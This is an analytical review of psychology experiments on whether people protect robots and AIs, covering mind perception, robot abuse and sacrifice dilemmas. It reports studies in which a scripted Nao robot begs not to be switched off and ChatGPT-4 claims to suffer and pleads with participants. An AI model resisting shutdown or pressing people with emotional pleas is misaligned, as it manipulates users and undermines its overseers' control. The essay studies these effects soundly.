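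The stories in the 2012 experiment probably worked by drawing attention to the victim's mind. They can't have worked by convincing participants that he had one, because nobody doubts that a young man has feelings, even if a text about him doesn't mention them. Something similar may have happened in the robot experiment. A participant might feel for a robot without believing that a robot could ever suffer, just as a reader can feel for a character in a novel while knowing that the character doesn't exist.

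However, sympathy for whoever has a story can't fully explain the results of Nijssen's second study, because the robot with agency had a story too. The robot's described feelings must have made some difference. But a story about feelings is probably more moving than one about initiative, so the study doesn't show whether participants believed the robot had feelings or were just touched by the description. Researchers could ask participants afterwards how much they think the robot can feel, and check whether those who remain unconvinced spare it just as often. They could also tell participants something about one of the injured people. If the robot's advantage then disappeared, it would have come largely from the contrast between an individual with a story and an anonymous group.

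### Disbelief in the scenario

Some participants may also have doubted that a robot can feel, which would have given them less reason to spare it. Such doubts would make the effect of the story smaller, so the experiment may underestimate how willing people would be to spare a robot they believed could suffer. Wang and Krumhuber's ratings suggest that these doubts are common, since even the robots with a social role scored only about a quarter of the maximum for emotion.

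Doubts about the emergency would have had the opposite effect on the headline, because participants who don't think the injured people are real may choose the surprising answer or click without thinking. Suppose 10 in every 100 participants answered "yes" or "no" at random. About 5 of them would spare the robot by chance, which is enough for a report that some people save robots at the expense of humans. But about 5 would do so after every story, so careless answers can't explain why participants spared the robot with feelings more often.

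Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study. Someone who reads about a robot's emotions and must then decide whether to sacrifice it can easily work out that the emotions are supposed to matter. Some participants may have tried to help by giving the expected answer. This would increase the effect of the humanising story, and perhaps of the feelings story in particular.

### Harming an AI for money

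*Reluctance to Harm AI* reports an experiment in which 394 people recruited online played an economic game with ChatGPT-4, which claimed it could suffer. In each of three rounds, participants could "harm" the AI for a small payment in real money or decline. The AI described its pain at length and pleaded with them to stop if they harmed it, and expressed gratitude and relief if they declined.

On average, participants harmed the AI in 1.8 of the three rounds, or 60 per cent of the time, and gave up the payment in the other 40 per cent. Very different patterns could produce this average. For example, 60 per cent of participants might have harmed the AI in every round while the others never did, or four fifths might have harmed it twice and one fifth once.

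Most participants remained sceptical that an AI can feel or suffer, so a firm belief that they were hurting something can't fully explain their hesitation. This makes it more plausible that a story about a robot could also move readers without convincing them that the robot feels. But the money participants turned down doesn't directly measure their concern for the AI. Some may have wanted to avoid reading another vivid description of pain, and others may have thought the payment too small.

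Participants might also care about what harming a robot would show about themselves. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study in which people watched videos of others mistreating robots, one participant said that someone who wants to treat a robot poorly would probably want to treat people poorly too. A person who thinks this way can object to kicking a robot while believing it feels nothing. This is a weaker reason to spare the robot in Nijssen's dilemma, because leaving injured people without help doesn't show good character either.

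The stakes in the two experiments are very different. Participants lose a little money if they decline to harm ChatGPT-4, but they leave a hypothetical group of people in danger if they decline to sacrifice Nijssen's robot. Many people might give up a small payment to avoid an unpleasant exchange with a machine, yet switch that machine off without hesitation to save a stranger.

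## Does believing that a robot can suffer make people protect it?

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found that people think it more painful to harm beings they believe can feel. This fits Nijssen's finding that participants were more reluctant to sacrifice a robot after reading about its feelings. But people might protect a robot because they think it can suffer, or they might think it can suffer because they already feel that someone has wronged it. Experiments support both explanations, though several of the effects involving robots are small.

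### Two dimensions of mind

Gray and colleagues asked visitors to a survey website to compare 13 characters. Seven were living humans, from a fetus to the respondent, and the others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet, which responds to people with facial expressions, gaze and babbling. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared every possible pair of characters, making 78 comparisons per survey. The analysis included 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

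They used factor analysis, which groups measurements that rise and fall together. Characters rated high for hunger, for example, also tended to be rated high for fear and pain. Eleven capacities formed a dimension that the researchers called experience, which accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. The other seven, including self-control, morality, memory and planning, formed agency, which accounted for 8 per cent.

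Some capacities fit both dimensions almost equally well. Gray and colleagues report a loading for each capacity, which measures how closely it goes with a dimension. Consciousness has loadings of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, while hunger has loadings of 0.97 and 0.15. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that it was premature to conclude from this survey that people think of mental life as having two core components.

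The robot scored very low on experience. A commentator at Econlib, an economics website, reads the published chart as putting the robot's score at virtually zero. Li reported in *The Harvard Crimson* that respondents put God at the robot's level, below a dead person. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) cites the survey as evidence that people may attribute high agency to artificial entities but little capacity to be wronged. Wang and Krumhuber's ratings showed the same pattern.

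Experience and agency were linked to different moral judgements. In one survey, respondents judged which character it would be more painful for them to harm, and their answers correlated strongly with experience (r = 0.85) but only weakly with agency (r = 0.26). In another survey, judgements about which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (r = 0.82) and weakly with experience (r = 0.22). Gray and colleagues connect this to an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong.

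In a third survey, which resembled a rescue dilemma, respondents imagined an event that would destroy all traces of two characters, and chose which one to save. Their choices correlated with both the characters' perceived experience (the ability to feel) and their perceived agency (the ability to think and plan). Since people seem to value agency as well as experience when they decide whom to save, a robot's apparent lack of feeling may matter less for whether they would save it than for whether they would mind hurting it.

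### Why the correlation isn't enough

A correlation of 0.85 is high, but it comes from the average ratings of 13 characters. If we treat the characters as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.95. We also can't tell from the correlation whether respondents who thought Kismet could feel were less willing to harm it than those who thought it couldn't. Few respondents completed more than one survey, so the researchers could rarely compare one person's answers about feeling and harm.

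The characters also differed in many ways besides experience. Unlike a robot, a baby is alive, human, helpless and someone's child. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe and colleagues, 2017) also points out that it was unclear what it would mean to "harm" a character that can't feel pain.

Believing that a robot can suffer could correlate with protecting it even if the belief has no effect on behaviour. Suppose 40 out of 100 people feel protective towards a robot because it has big eyes. They refuse to hit it and, when asked, say that it can feel. The other 60 hit it and say that it can't. Belief and protection are then perfectly correlated, but persuading one of the 60 that the robot can feel might not change what that person does.

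Looks seem to affect how people respond to robots. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, 201 people watched videos of someone abusing a spider-like robot, a two-footed robot or a humanoid one. They reported more anger and guilt over the two-footed and humanoid robots than over the spider-like one. But their faces showed the most anger over the two-footed robot, which they found the eeriest, rather than over the most humanlike one. The experiment varied the robots' looks but not what participants read about the robots' feelings, so the anger may have come from believing the robots felt pain or from the looks themselves.

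### Harm can make people see a mind

*The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) tested the reverse direction, whether harming a victim changes how much mind people attribute to it. In one story, a research scientist stabbed George, a "highly complex social robot", with a scalpel. Participants who read about the stabbing attributed more mind to George. The same happened with a corpse, and with a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose nurse deliberately unplugged his food supply. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, participants even saw such victims as more capable of self-control and planning, which have little to do with being hurt.

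Ward's explanation is that when people sense that something wrong is happening, they assume it must be happening to someone. This didn't apply to a victim who obviously had a mind. Participants who read that a boss had physically abused a woman called Sharon attributed less mind to her, and less ability to feel pain, than those who read that he had behaved normally. Ward and colleagues relate this to dehumanisation, in which people deny human qualities to others.

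Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, used pictures instead of stories. Each of the 253 participants saw one of eight computer-generated images of a human or robotic character. The character's face was either unhurt or badly burned, and a hand held out either a taser or a flower. Participants then rated the character's mind on a seven-point scale, with items including emotions, hunger, fear and awareness. The table gives the average ratings.

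| Object in the hand | Robot, burned | Robot, unhurt | Human, burned | Human, unhurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taser | 2.28 | 2.00 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| Flower | 2.42 | 2.26 | 5.37 | 4.05 |

Across all the images, participants attributed significantly more mind to burned characters. But the burn mattered far less than whether the character was a human or a robot. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were 0.03 for the burn and 0.37 for the type of character.

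The result for the robot alone is weak. The burn raised its average mind rating by only 0.22 points. If the eight groups were about equal in size, the standard error of that gain is roughly 0.24, so it could easily be due to chance. Most of the overall effect came from the human with the flower. Being hurt raised the human's mind rating, although it had not raised Sharon's. Küster and Swiderska found no significant difference between the robot's gain and the human's, but they acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small to detect one.

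They also found that burned characters seemed more capable of pain and drew more empathy. Once they adjusted for pain and empathy, the burn had no remaining effect on perceived mind. This result fits the idea that people first see pain and feel sympathy, and then attribute a mind. However, participants gave all of these ratings after seeing the same picture, so the adjustment can't establish the order.

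Two replications in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) provide better evidence about robots. Participants thought a robot was more capable of feeling pain when someone had harmed it. Wieringa and colleagues found no evidence that this effect depended on whether the robot could detect and simulate emotions. The results for perceived mind as a whole were less clear, because harm had direct and indirect effects in opposite directions.

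Helping a robot can have this effect too, as harming it can. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports, in its review of earlier work, that people who saw someone help a damaged robot thought it more capable of feeling and gave it more moral consideration.

Suppose a woman sees someone kick a robot, objects, and afterwards says the robot could feel it. She may have objected because she believed it was in pain. Or she may have seen the kick as wrong straight away and inferred the pain from that. Both could also be true, with each thought strengthening the other. The inference from wrongness to pain might be weaker for a robot in a sinking boat than it was for George, because Ward and colleagues' stories involved intentional harm and nobody sinks the boat on purpose.

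### Telling people that a robot can feel

Researchers have to change people's beliefs to test whether belief leads to protection. Nijssen used stories about feelings and agency to do this in research on sacrifice. Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which participants gave robots more moral standing when the robots were described as able to feel, but not when they were described as able to think. This may not isolate the effect of feeling, however. Harris and Anthis note that in Lee's research, changing a robot's apparent capacity to be wronged also changed how much agency people attributed to it.

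Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *Pay Them No Mind*, gave 193 people one of two introductions to a robot. One described a robot that had its own personality, got upset when people mistreated it, and had felt excited and a little nervous before its first experiment. The other described a robot that did much the same things, but only because it was programmed to, and that felt nothing. Everyone then read about a person mistreating the robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off after it had asked to stay on.

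Participants condemned the mistreatment slightly more if they had read that the robot had a mind, with an average of 3.27 versus 2.96 on a seven-point scale. The difference was statistically significant, but both averages were below the midpoint.

One reason may be that many readers did not believe the introduction, which may also have been a problem with Nijssen's stories. In a pilot study, 51 people read longer versions of the two texts and rated the robot's mental capacities on a five-point scale. The average was 1.90 for the robot described as having no mind and 2.64 for the one described as having a mind, and both are on the "incapable" side of the scale. The two introductions also differed in how they described the robot's ability to think as well as feel, so we can't attribute the difference to suffering alone.

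In a second experiment, 67 people read one of the introductions and then interacted with Vector, a toy-sized robot. Afterwards they picked one of four reviews to go on display beside Vector at the laboratory's open day. All four were positive, but two were condescending, including one that called Vector "a silly little robot". Participants who had read that Vector had a mind were no less likely to choose a condescending review.

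This is weak evidence that belief doesn't affect behaviour. With about 33 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 30 percentage points. A rude review is also a very mild form of mistreatment, and some participants may have found it funny. But Keijsers and colleagues suggest a reason why believing that a robot has a mind might sometimes fail to protect it. Bullies want to intimidate or humiliate their victims, and there is no point in humiliating something you think has no mind.

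### Eleven features at once

These experiments each changed only one or two things about a robot. Ladak and colleagues compared 11 features in a conjoint experiment, a method from market research. They showed each of 1,163 people in the United States 13 pairs of artificial beings, described in a table, and asked them to choose the one in each pair that it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw seven of the 11 features, and the researchers varied these at random between pairs.

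Randomisation makes it possible to isolate a single feature. If one AI expresses emotions and cooperates with people while the other does neither, a participant's choice between them doesn't show which feature mattered. But over thousands of random pairs, the AIs that express emotions are on average just as cooperative, intelligent and humanlike as those that don't. Any difference in how often participants choose them must then come from the expression of emotions. The effect is

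P(participant chooses the AI, if it expresses emotions to a great extent) − P(participant chooses the AI, if it expresses none)

averaged over the random combinations of the other features. The table gives the largest effect for each feature, in percentage points.

| Feature | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements to a great extent | Not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 22.1 |
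| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | 17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body | No body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | 12.2 |
| Provides social companionship | Provides entertainment | 11.5 |
| Communicates in human language to a great extent | Not at all | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously to a great extent | Not at all | 10.6 |
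| Runs a complex program to a great extent | Not at all | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent | Somewhat | 8.4 |

Expressing emotions had about twice the effect of autonomy and a clearly larger effect than trying to avoid damage. The difference between expressing emotions and acting on moral judgements was too small to say which matters more. Participants had to pick one AI from every pair, so the average AI had a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The reported effects imply that participants chose an AI that expressed strong emotions about 61 per cent of the time and one that expressed none about 39 per cent of the time, which is the difference of 22.1 points.

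The experiment is less informative about suffering than this ranking suggests, because Ladak and colleagues described only how the AIs behaved, not whether they could feel. They did this deliberately, since some people think an AI can't have feelings. A participant could favour an AI that expresses emotions because it seems to have them, or because it seems friendly or human. Trying to avoid damage might also be a sign of pain, but a robot vacuum cleaner also avoids damage when it stops at the top of the stairs.

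Participants also compared AIs only with each other. Even someone who thinks harming any AI is about as bad as breaking a toaster had to choose one from each pair. So the effects show which AIs people would rather not harm, but not how strongly they object to harming them or whether they would save such an AI before a person.

### Friendly robots and dangerous ones

In the conjoint experiment, moral judgement and the recognition of emotions were among the three strongest influences on concern for AIs, and moral judgement mattered as much as the expression of emotions. This would be surprising if concern depended mainly on whether AIs seem able to feel. In the 2007 survey, morality and the recognition of emotions were both part of agency, which was associated with blame and not with reluctance to harm.

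Ladak and colleagues think this is because people see AIs as a threat. On this view, people care about an AI only if it means well, and four of the five strongest features suggest that it does. The survey by Gray and colleagues could easily have missed such an effect, because none of its descriptions made a character sound dangerous.

Piazza, Landy and Goodwin argued in 2014 that a being's harmfulness affects its moral standing separately from what it can think or feel. This would explain why many people would feel worse about hurting a rabbit than a rat, although few of them would say that the rat feels less pain.

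With robots, however, it's hard to separate the effects of harmfulness and perceived mind. In three experiments reported in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) found that people attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. So people may care less about a harmful robot because it is harmful, or because they think it feels less. The same problem affects the conjoint results, since participants may have assumed that an AI with a conscience can also feel guilt.

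People may also protect robots because they are useful, but the conjoint experiment gives this explanation less support. Participants barely preferred AIs that work for a business over AIs that provide entertainment, and they preferred companions to both. If people mainly wanted to protect what is useful, one might expect them to favor the business AIs much more strongly over the entertainment AIs. The preference for companions could reflect either their usefulness or the greater emotion that Wang and Krumhuber's participants saw in social robots.

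Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people about two robots that are equally hostile to humans, one that can feel pain and one that can't. If people think it is worse to torture the one that feels pain, then suffering matters to them even when the robot has a bad character. The effects that Ladak and colleagues report don't show whether this is so, because they are averages over all kinds of AI. The average effect of 22 points for expressing emotions could come from a similar effect on every AI, or from a large effect on cooperative AIs and almost none on uncooperative ones.

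## Do cries and pleas change what people do to a robot?

Ladak and colleagues asked people which AI it would be worse to harm, but nobody in their experiment had to harm one. Other researchers have asked adults in a room with a robot to hurt it or switch it off. Many participants seemed to feel for the robot, but most of them still did as asked.

### Shocks, hammers and an off switch

Christoph Bartneck, who studies how people interact with robots, ran several of these experiments with colleagues. One copied Stanley Milgram's research on obedience, in which participants had to give a student increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The student received no real shocks but pretended to be in pain and eventually begged the participant to stop. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue.

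Bartneck's team put a robot in the student's place. Every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent in Milgram's corresponding experiment, according to *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). The two groups took part decades apart, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. Bartneck's participants showed compassion for the robot and felt uncomfortable, but this didn't stop any of them from going to the maximum.

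In another experiment, all the participants destroyed a small robot with a hammer when instructed to. Most giggled or laughed while hitting it, which Horstmann and colleagues think may have been a release of tension. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, concede that this experiment may have measured obedience more than robot abuse, and that the robots were very simple and cheap. The robot's behavior still seems to have mattered somewhat. Ladak and colleagues, summarizing Bartneck's research, report that participants ordered to destroy a robot were less destructive if it was intelligent.

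Bartneck and colleagues also had participants play a cooperative game with a robot and then switch it off. Participants hesitated about three times as long if the robot had made agreeable and intelligent suggestions during the game. The researchers argue that people hesitate to switch off a robot that seems alive. But participants may also have been sorry to lose a good partner, as someone might be when closing a good chess program.

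### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues tested whether a robot's plea changes what people do when nobody has ordered them to do anything. At the University of Duisburg-Essen, 85 people, nearly all of them students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. They thought they were helping to test an algorithm, but an experimenter in another room chose the robot's replies from a script.

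With some participants, the robot was chatty. It said it was looking forward to its birthday and claimed to have eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it kept to the task and recorded their answers. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again.

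Thirteen of these 43 people (30 per cent) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot made no plea. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 to 42 percentage points, so the plea clearly had an effect, but its size is uncertain. Whether the robot had been chatty made no significant difference to how many people left it on.

The researchers asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they did so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, including a 21-year-old man who wrote that a good human doesn't want to make anything or anyone feel fear. Six didn't want to act against the robot's will, and three pointed out that they had a free choice. Two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's behaviour. The plea expressed both a fear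 and a wish, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apparent experience from that of apparent agency, though the reasons people gave suggest that both mattered.

Even so, 30 of the 43 people switched off a robot that had just begged them not to. Some of them may have thought the experimenter wanted it off. When participants rated whether the loudspeaker message sounded like a request or a free choice, their answers varied widely, and the average was close to the middle of the scale.

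People who switched the robot off took 10.0 seconds on average after it pleaded, compared with 4.7 seconds when it didn't. Horstmann and colleagues measured the time from when the robot finished speaking, so the extra seconds weren't spent listening. The table breaks these times down by how the robot had behaved earlier.

| Earlier behaviour | Plea | Average hesitation (seconds) | Standard deviation |
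|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty | Yes | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Chatty | No | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Task-focused | Yes | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Task-focused | No | 4.3 | 2.5 |

People hesitated longest over the task-focused robot, even though they liked the chatty one better, which is the opposite of what one would expect if hesitation measured concern for the robot. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the task-focused robot's sudden outburst contradicted people's impression of it, and that they needed time to make sense of it. A few people probably account for much of the 14.4-second average, since the standard deviation is larger than the average and hesitation times can't be negative.

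Liking the robot seemed to make switching it off more stressful, though the effect was small. Participants with very negative attitudes to robots took about the same time to switch it off whether or not it objected. Horstmann and colleagues note that participants probably knew somebody was observing them, which may have made some of them kinder than they would be at home. Researchers could test how much the robot itself contributed by having a printer make the same plea.

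### Watching someone hurt a robot

People also react to a robot's apparent pain when they can do nothing about it. In a study that Horstmann and colleagues describe, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed participants a video of someone torturing Pleo, a dinosaur robot. Participants became physiologically aroused and expressed concern for the robot. But their arousal doesn't show what they felt, because a viewer could be sorry for Pleo, disgusted with the torturer or startled.

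Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues then used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, while participants watched someone mistreat a human or Pleo. Horstmann and colleagues report that both produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are involved in emotion. Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, emphasise that activity in the right limbic system was significantly higher for violence against a human. Both descriptions can be true if the same regions responded to both victims but more strongly to the human.

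Suzuki and colleagues timed such responses with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their 15 participants, 12 of them men, saw photographs of human and robot hands for half a second each. The painful pictures showed, for example, a knife cutting a finger, while the matching harmless ones showed the knife slightly away from the hand.

Painful pictures produced a larger response than harmless ones between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, whether the hand was human or robotic. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, the difference was significant only for human hands. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people empathise with robots too, but that the process begins more weakly, perhaps because it is harder to take a robot's perspective.

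The evidence that the response starts out weaker for robot hands is limited. A significant effect for human hands and a non-significant one for robot hands don't establish that the two effects differ. The direct test of that difference gave a p-value of 0.079, and the researchers call for caution. The later response, which occurred for both kinds of hand, might not reflect sympathy. On some trials, participants had to press a button to say whether the picture was painful, so they had a reason to sort every picture. Recognising a picture as painful takes some thought but not necessarily any sympathy. When participants rated the pictures afterwards, the difference in pain ratings between the painful and harmless pictures was larger for human hands than for robot hands.

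In a more recent study, *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 students photographs of human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing the cheek or another part of the face. They measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain with near-infrared light and found no significant difference between responses to human and robot pain. They also found no significant difference between faces with a needle and faces without one, so their measurements may not have picked up a response to pain, and the study doesn't show that participants felt equally for humans and robots.

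The students rated faces with needles as being in more pain than faces without them, and humans as being in more pain than robots. The needle raised the ratings by almost exactly the same amount for both, so the gap between humans and robots was nearly the same when nobody appeared to be hurt.

Chin and colleagues also gave participants an empathy questionnaire, part of which measures personal distress, or how anxious and uneasy people feel in tense situations involving others. In one area of the brain, people who scored higher on personal distress responded more strongly to needles in both kinds of face. This may be a chance finding, since the researchers tested four empathy scales at 20 recording sites. If the link is real, it would suggest that some of the response to a robot's pain is the viewer's own discomfort. Discomfort can lead someone to help the robot or to look away.

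Even an identical brain response to a human and a robot wouldn't show that a person gives them equal weight. Bodily responses show that people react to a robot's apparent pain even if they say it feels nothing, but not whether they think anyone has been wronged or what they would give up to prevent it.

### Is abusing a robot as bad as abusing a person?

In 2015, Boston Dynamics published a video of its employees kicking Spot, a four-legged robot, to show how well it keeps its balance. Many commenters considered the kicks abusive. The company has since added a disclaimer to its videos that such treatment "does not irritate or harm the robot".

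Bartneck and Keijsers wanted to compare reactions to such abuse with reactions to the same abuse of a human. They used footage from Corridor Digital, a studio that had parodied the Boston Dynamics videos by filming an actor as the robot and then replacing him with a computer-generated robot. This gave them two versions of the same scenes, one with a human victim and one with a robot. In 14 clips, people insulted, kicked, shot at or otherwise tormented the victim. In two more, the victim fought back.

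They recruited 166 people online and showed each person one version. They excluded 39 who found the clips unrealistic or had seen them before, which left 127. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"), on which 2 meant "unacceptable" and 3 "frowned upon". The average for the 14 clips of abuse was 2.40 with the human victim and 2.53 with the robot, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With the excluded people included, the averages were 2.41 and 2.61, and the difference was closer to significance (p = 0.076).

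Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that participants considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human. A large difference on this scale is unlikely, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the main comparison runs from about 0.1 points in one direction to 0.4 in the other. But each participant saw only one kind of victim. Someone who calls kicking a robot "unacceptable" may be comparing it with how people normally treat robots, and someone else may use the same word for kicking a human but mean something much worse. If the same person had rated both, they might well have rated abusing the human as worse.

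Participants may have seen the robot as humanlike and objected to the harm it suffered, or they may have objected to the bullies, who seemed cruel whoever the victim was. The participant in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* who expected people who mistreat robots to mistreat humans too had a concern similar to the second. The philosopher Robert Sparrow also focuses on the abuser, arguing that abusing a robot can be wrong because of what it expresses about the person who does it.

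Bartneck and Keijsers favour the first explanation because of the two clips in which the victim fought back. Participants found fighting back more acceptable from the human (3.74) than from the robot (2.99), mainly because they saw the robot's actions as more abusive. The researchers reason that participants would have rated both clips alike if they had condemned abusive behaviour as such.

This argument isn't convincing. The victim attacked humans in both versions of these clips, and the only difference was whether the victim was a robot or a human. The ratings are therefore some evidence of how people judge a violent robot, but little evidence of how they regard an injured one. If participants had seen the robot as humanlike, they might also have allowed it to defend itself as a human may. Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right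 of self-defence, much as many people think about animals. Participants may also have found a violent robot threatening.

Researchers could test the two explanations by showing people the same kicks with and without the Boston Dynamics disclaimer that the robot isn't harmed, and measuring how much the disclaimer reduces condemnation. It should reassure viewers who worry about the robot, but not those who think that kicking it reveals a nasty character.

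### Imagined choices and real ones

Most of the evidence about whom people would save comes from imagined emergencies, so its value depends on how well people's answers predict what they do. The best-known test of this is the mouse experiment in Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets's *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). In it, 192 students faced caged mice and had 20 seconds to decide whether to redirect an electric shock from five mice to one. An experimenter had told them the shock would be very painful but not lethal, though the machine didn't actually shock any mice. Another 83 students only read about the dilemma.

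Most people pressed the real button, and most of those asked hypothetically said they would press it, but the share who refused was 16 per cent with the real button and 34 per cent with the hypothetical question. With these sample sizes, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 29 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters to the finding that most adults save a human before a dog, but it matters much more to a claim that some people would spare a robot at the expense of humans, because that claim depends on a minority.

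Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict their behaviour. One to two weeks before the laboratory session, the students in the real group judged ten hypothetical dilemmas about harming one to save more. These judgements didn't significantly predict whether the students pressed the button, but did predict how quickly they decided and how much doubt and discomfort they felt. Among the students who only read about the mice, judgements of the same ten dilemmas predicted their answer to the mouse dilemma.

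Evans and Brandt objected that this contrast doesn't show that the dilemmas predict imagined choices better than real ones. When they tested that difference directly, it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept the point in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, but note that the study was too small for this test. It had less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They maintain that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour, and they call for larger replications. It's still unclear how well people's answers predict what they would do.

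Some participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake, but Bostyn and Roets report that their results didn't change when they left out the most sceptical participants. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the mouse study wasn't the first to compare hypothetical and real-life decisions. In one of their own experiments, participants' decisions affected how charitable meals were distributed among children. Bostyn and Roets reply that taking away a benefit differs from inflicting pain on an animal in front of you.

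In the mouse study, people were more willing to cause harm in a real situation than in a hypothetical one. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues that found the same pattern when people could harm others for money. If this applied to robots, fewer people would spare a robot in a real emergency than say they would. But a robot that cries out in the same room could affect people more than a written description does. Bartneck and Keijsers cite an experiment in which people punished a physically present robot less severely than its virtual copy, although other studies found no difference between physical and virtual robots. A simple test would be to describe the begging Nao to people, ask whether they would leave it on, and compare the share who say yes with the 30 per cent who did.

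No human dies when a robot is switched off, so none of these studies involves a choice between rescuing a robot and rescuing a person. Horstmann's participants could do what the robot asked without harming anyone. Participants in the mouse experiment did have to choose between victims, but the victims were all mice, and saving five meant directing the shock at the sixth. A realistic rescue dilemma with a robot and a person would be hard to stage. Bostyn and colleagues used mice because human victims would have had to give informed consent, and the dilemma changes if the victim has volunteered.

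## Would adults value a robot with a human mind as they value a human?

Nao, Pleo and Vector are obviously not human, and people may have good reason to think they feel nothing. Adults might care less about a robot because they doubt it can feel, or simply because it is a robot. If the second explanation is right, even a robot with a fully human mind would come after a human. Caviola and colleagues used gifted chimpanzees to separate these explanations for animals. The equivalent test for robots is to describe one that equals a human in body and mind and see whether people still care less about it.

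The test works only if participants believe the description. Suppose a participant's concern for the robot is

concern = p × w

where p is how likely the participant thinks it is that the robot feels, and w is the concern they would have for it if they were certain, with a human at 1. A participant who is certain that the robot feels, but gives it a quarter of a human's weight, has a concern of 0.25. So does a participant who would value a feeling robot fully but sees only a one in four chance that it feels. Their ratings are identical, though only the participant who is certain discounts the robot for being a robot.

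### One photograph, two labels

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six online studies of how people react to robots that pass for human. In four of them, participants saw a picture of a real person. The researchers told some that it showed a human and others that it showed an advanced humanoid robot, so any difference between the two groups' answers must come from the label.

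Study 1 asked how "creeped out", uneasy and unnerved participants would feel. The other three studies described the human or robot as a shop employee and asked about the shop, for instance how comfortable participants would be shopping there. The table gives average answers on scales from 0 to 10, where higher is more favourable. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. The samples also include a third group, who judged something else.

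| Study | Participants | Measure | Human | Humanlike robot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Comfort with the human or robot | 7.01 | 5.67 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 301 | Comfort shopping at a pharmacy | 9.11 | 5.35 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 201 (no third group) | Opinion of a health shop and its service | 6.83 | 5.27 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 610 | Opinion of a shop | 6.44 | 5.67 | 0.30 |

The robot label lowered the ratings every time, though by very different amounts. The faces were human, so a strange appearance alone doesn't explain the lower ratings. Robots that exist today were rated even lower, at 4.30 in Study 1 and 3.92 in Study 2.

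In Study 5, a third group first rated the employee believing she was human, then learned that she was a robot and rated her again. Their second ratings averaged 5.53, about the same as those of the group that had known from the start.

De Freitas and colleagues call this pattern anti-robot speciesism. They use the term loosely, since robots are not a species, to mean treating robots differently because they are not human. But comfort in a shop is a poor measure of moral concern, because people can feel uneasy around someone and still save that person before a dog. None of these four studies asked whether it would be wrong to harm the robot, or whom to save.

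### Robots in a radioactive mine

In Study 6, the researchers did ask about harm. After they excluded people who failed a comprehension check, 519 participants remained. All read that humans had created a robot "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally", and watched an AI-generated video in which the robot introduced itself. A control group learned nothing more. A second group read that the robots work in places too hazardous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where the radiation damages them and they die early. A third group read that the robots wore out and died over time, so the researchers could check whether merely mentioning death made a difference.

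Participants then rated how much they agreed that the robot could understand being harmed and contemplate its own existence. They also rated four statements of moral concern, including that it would be wrong to harm the robot intentionally or to let it die when this could be avoided. Both scales ran from 0 to 100.

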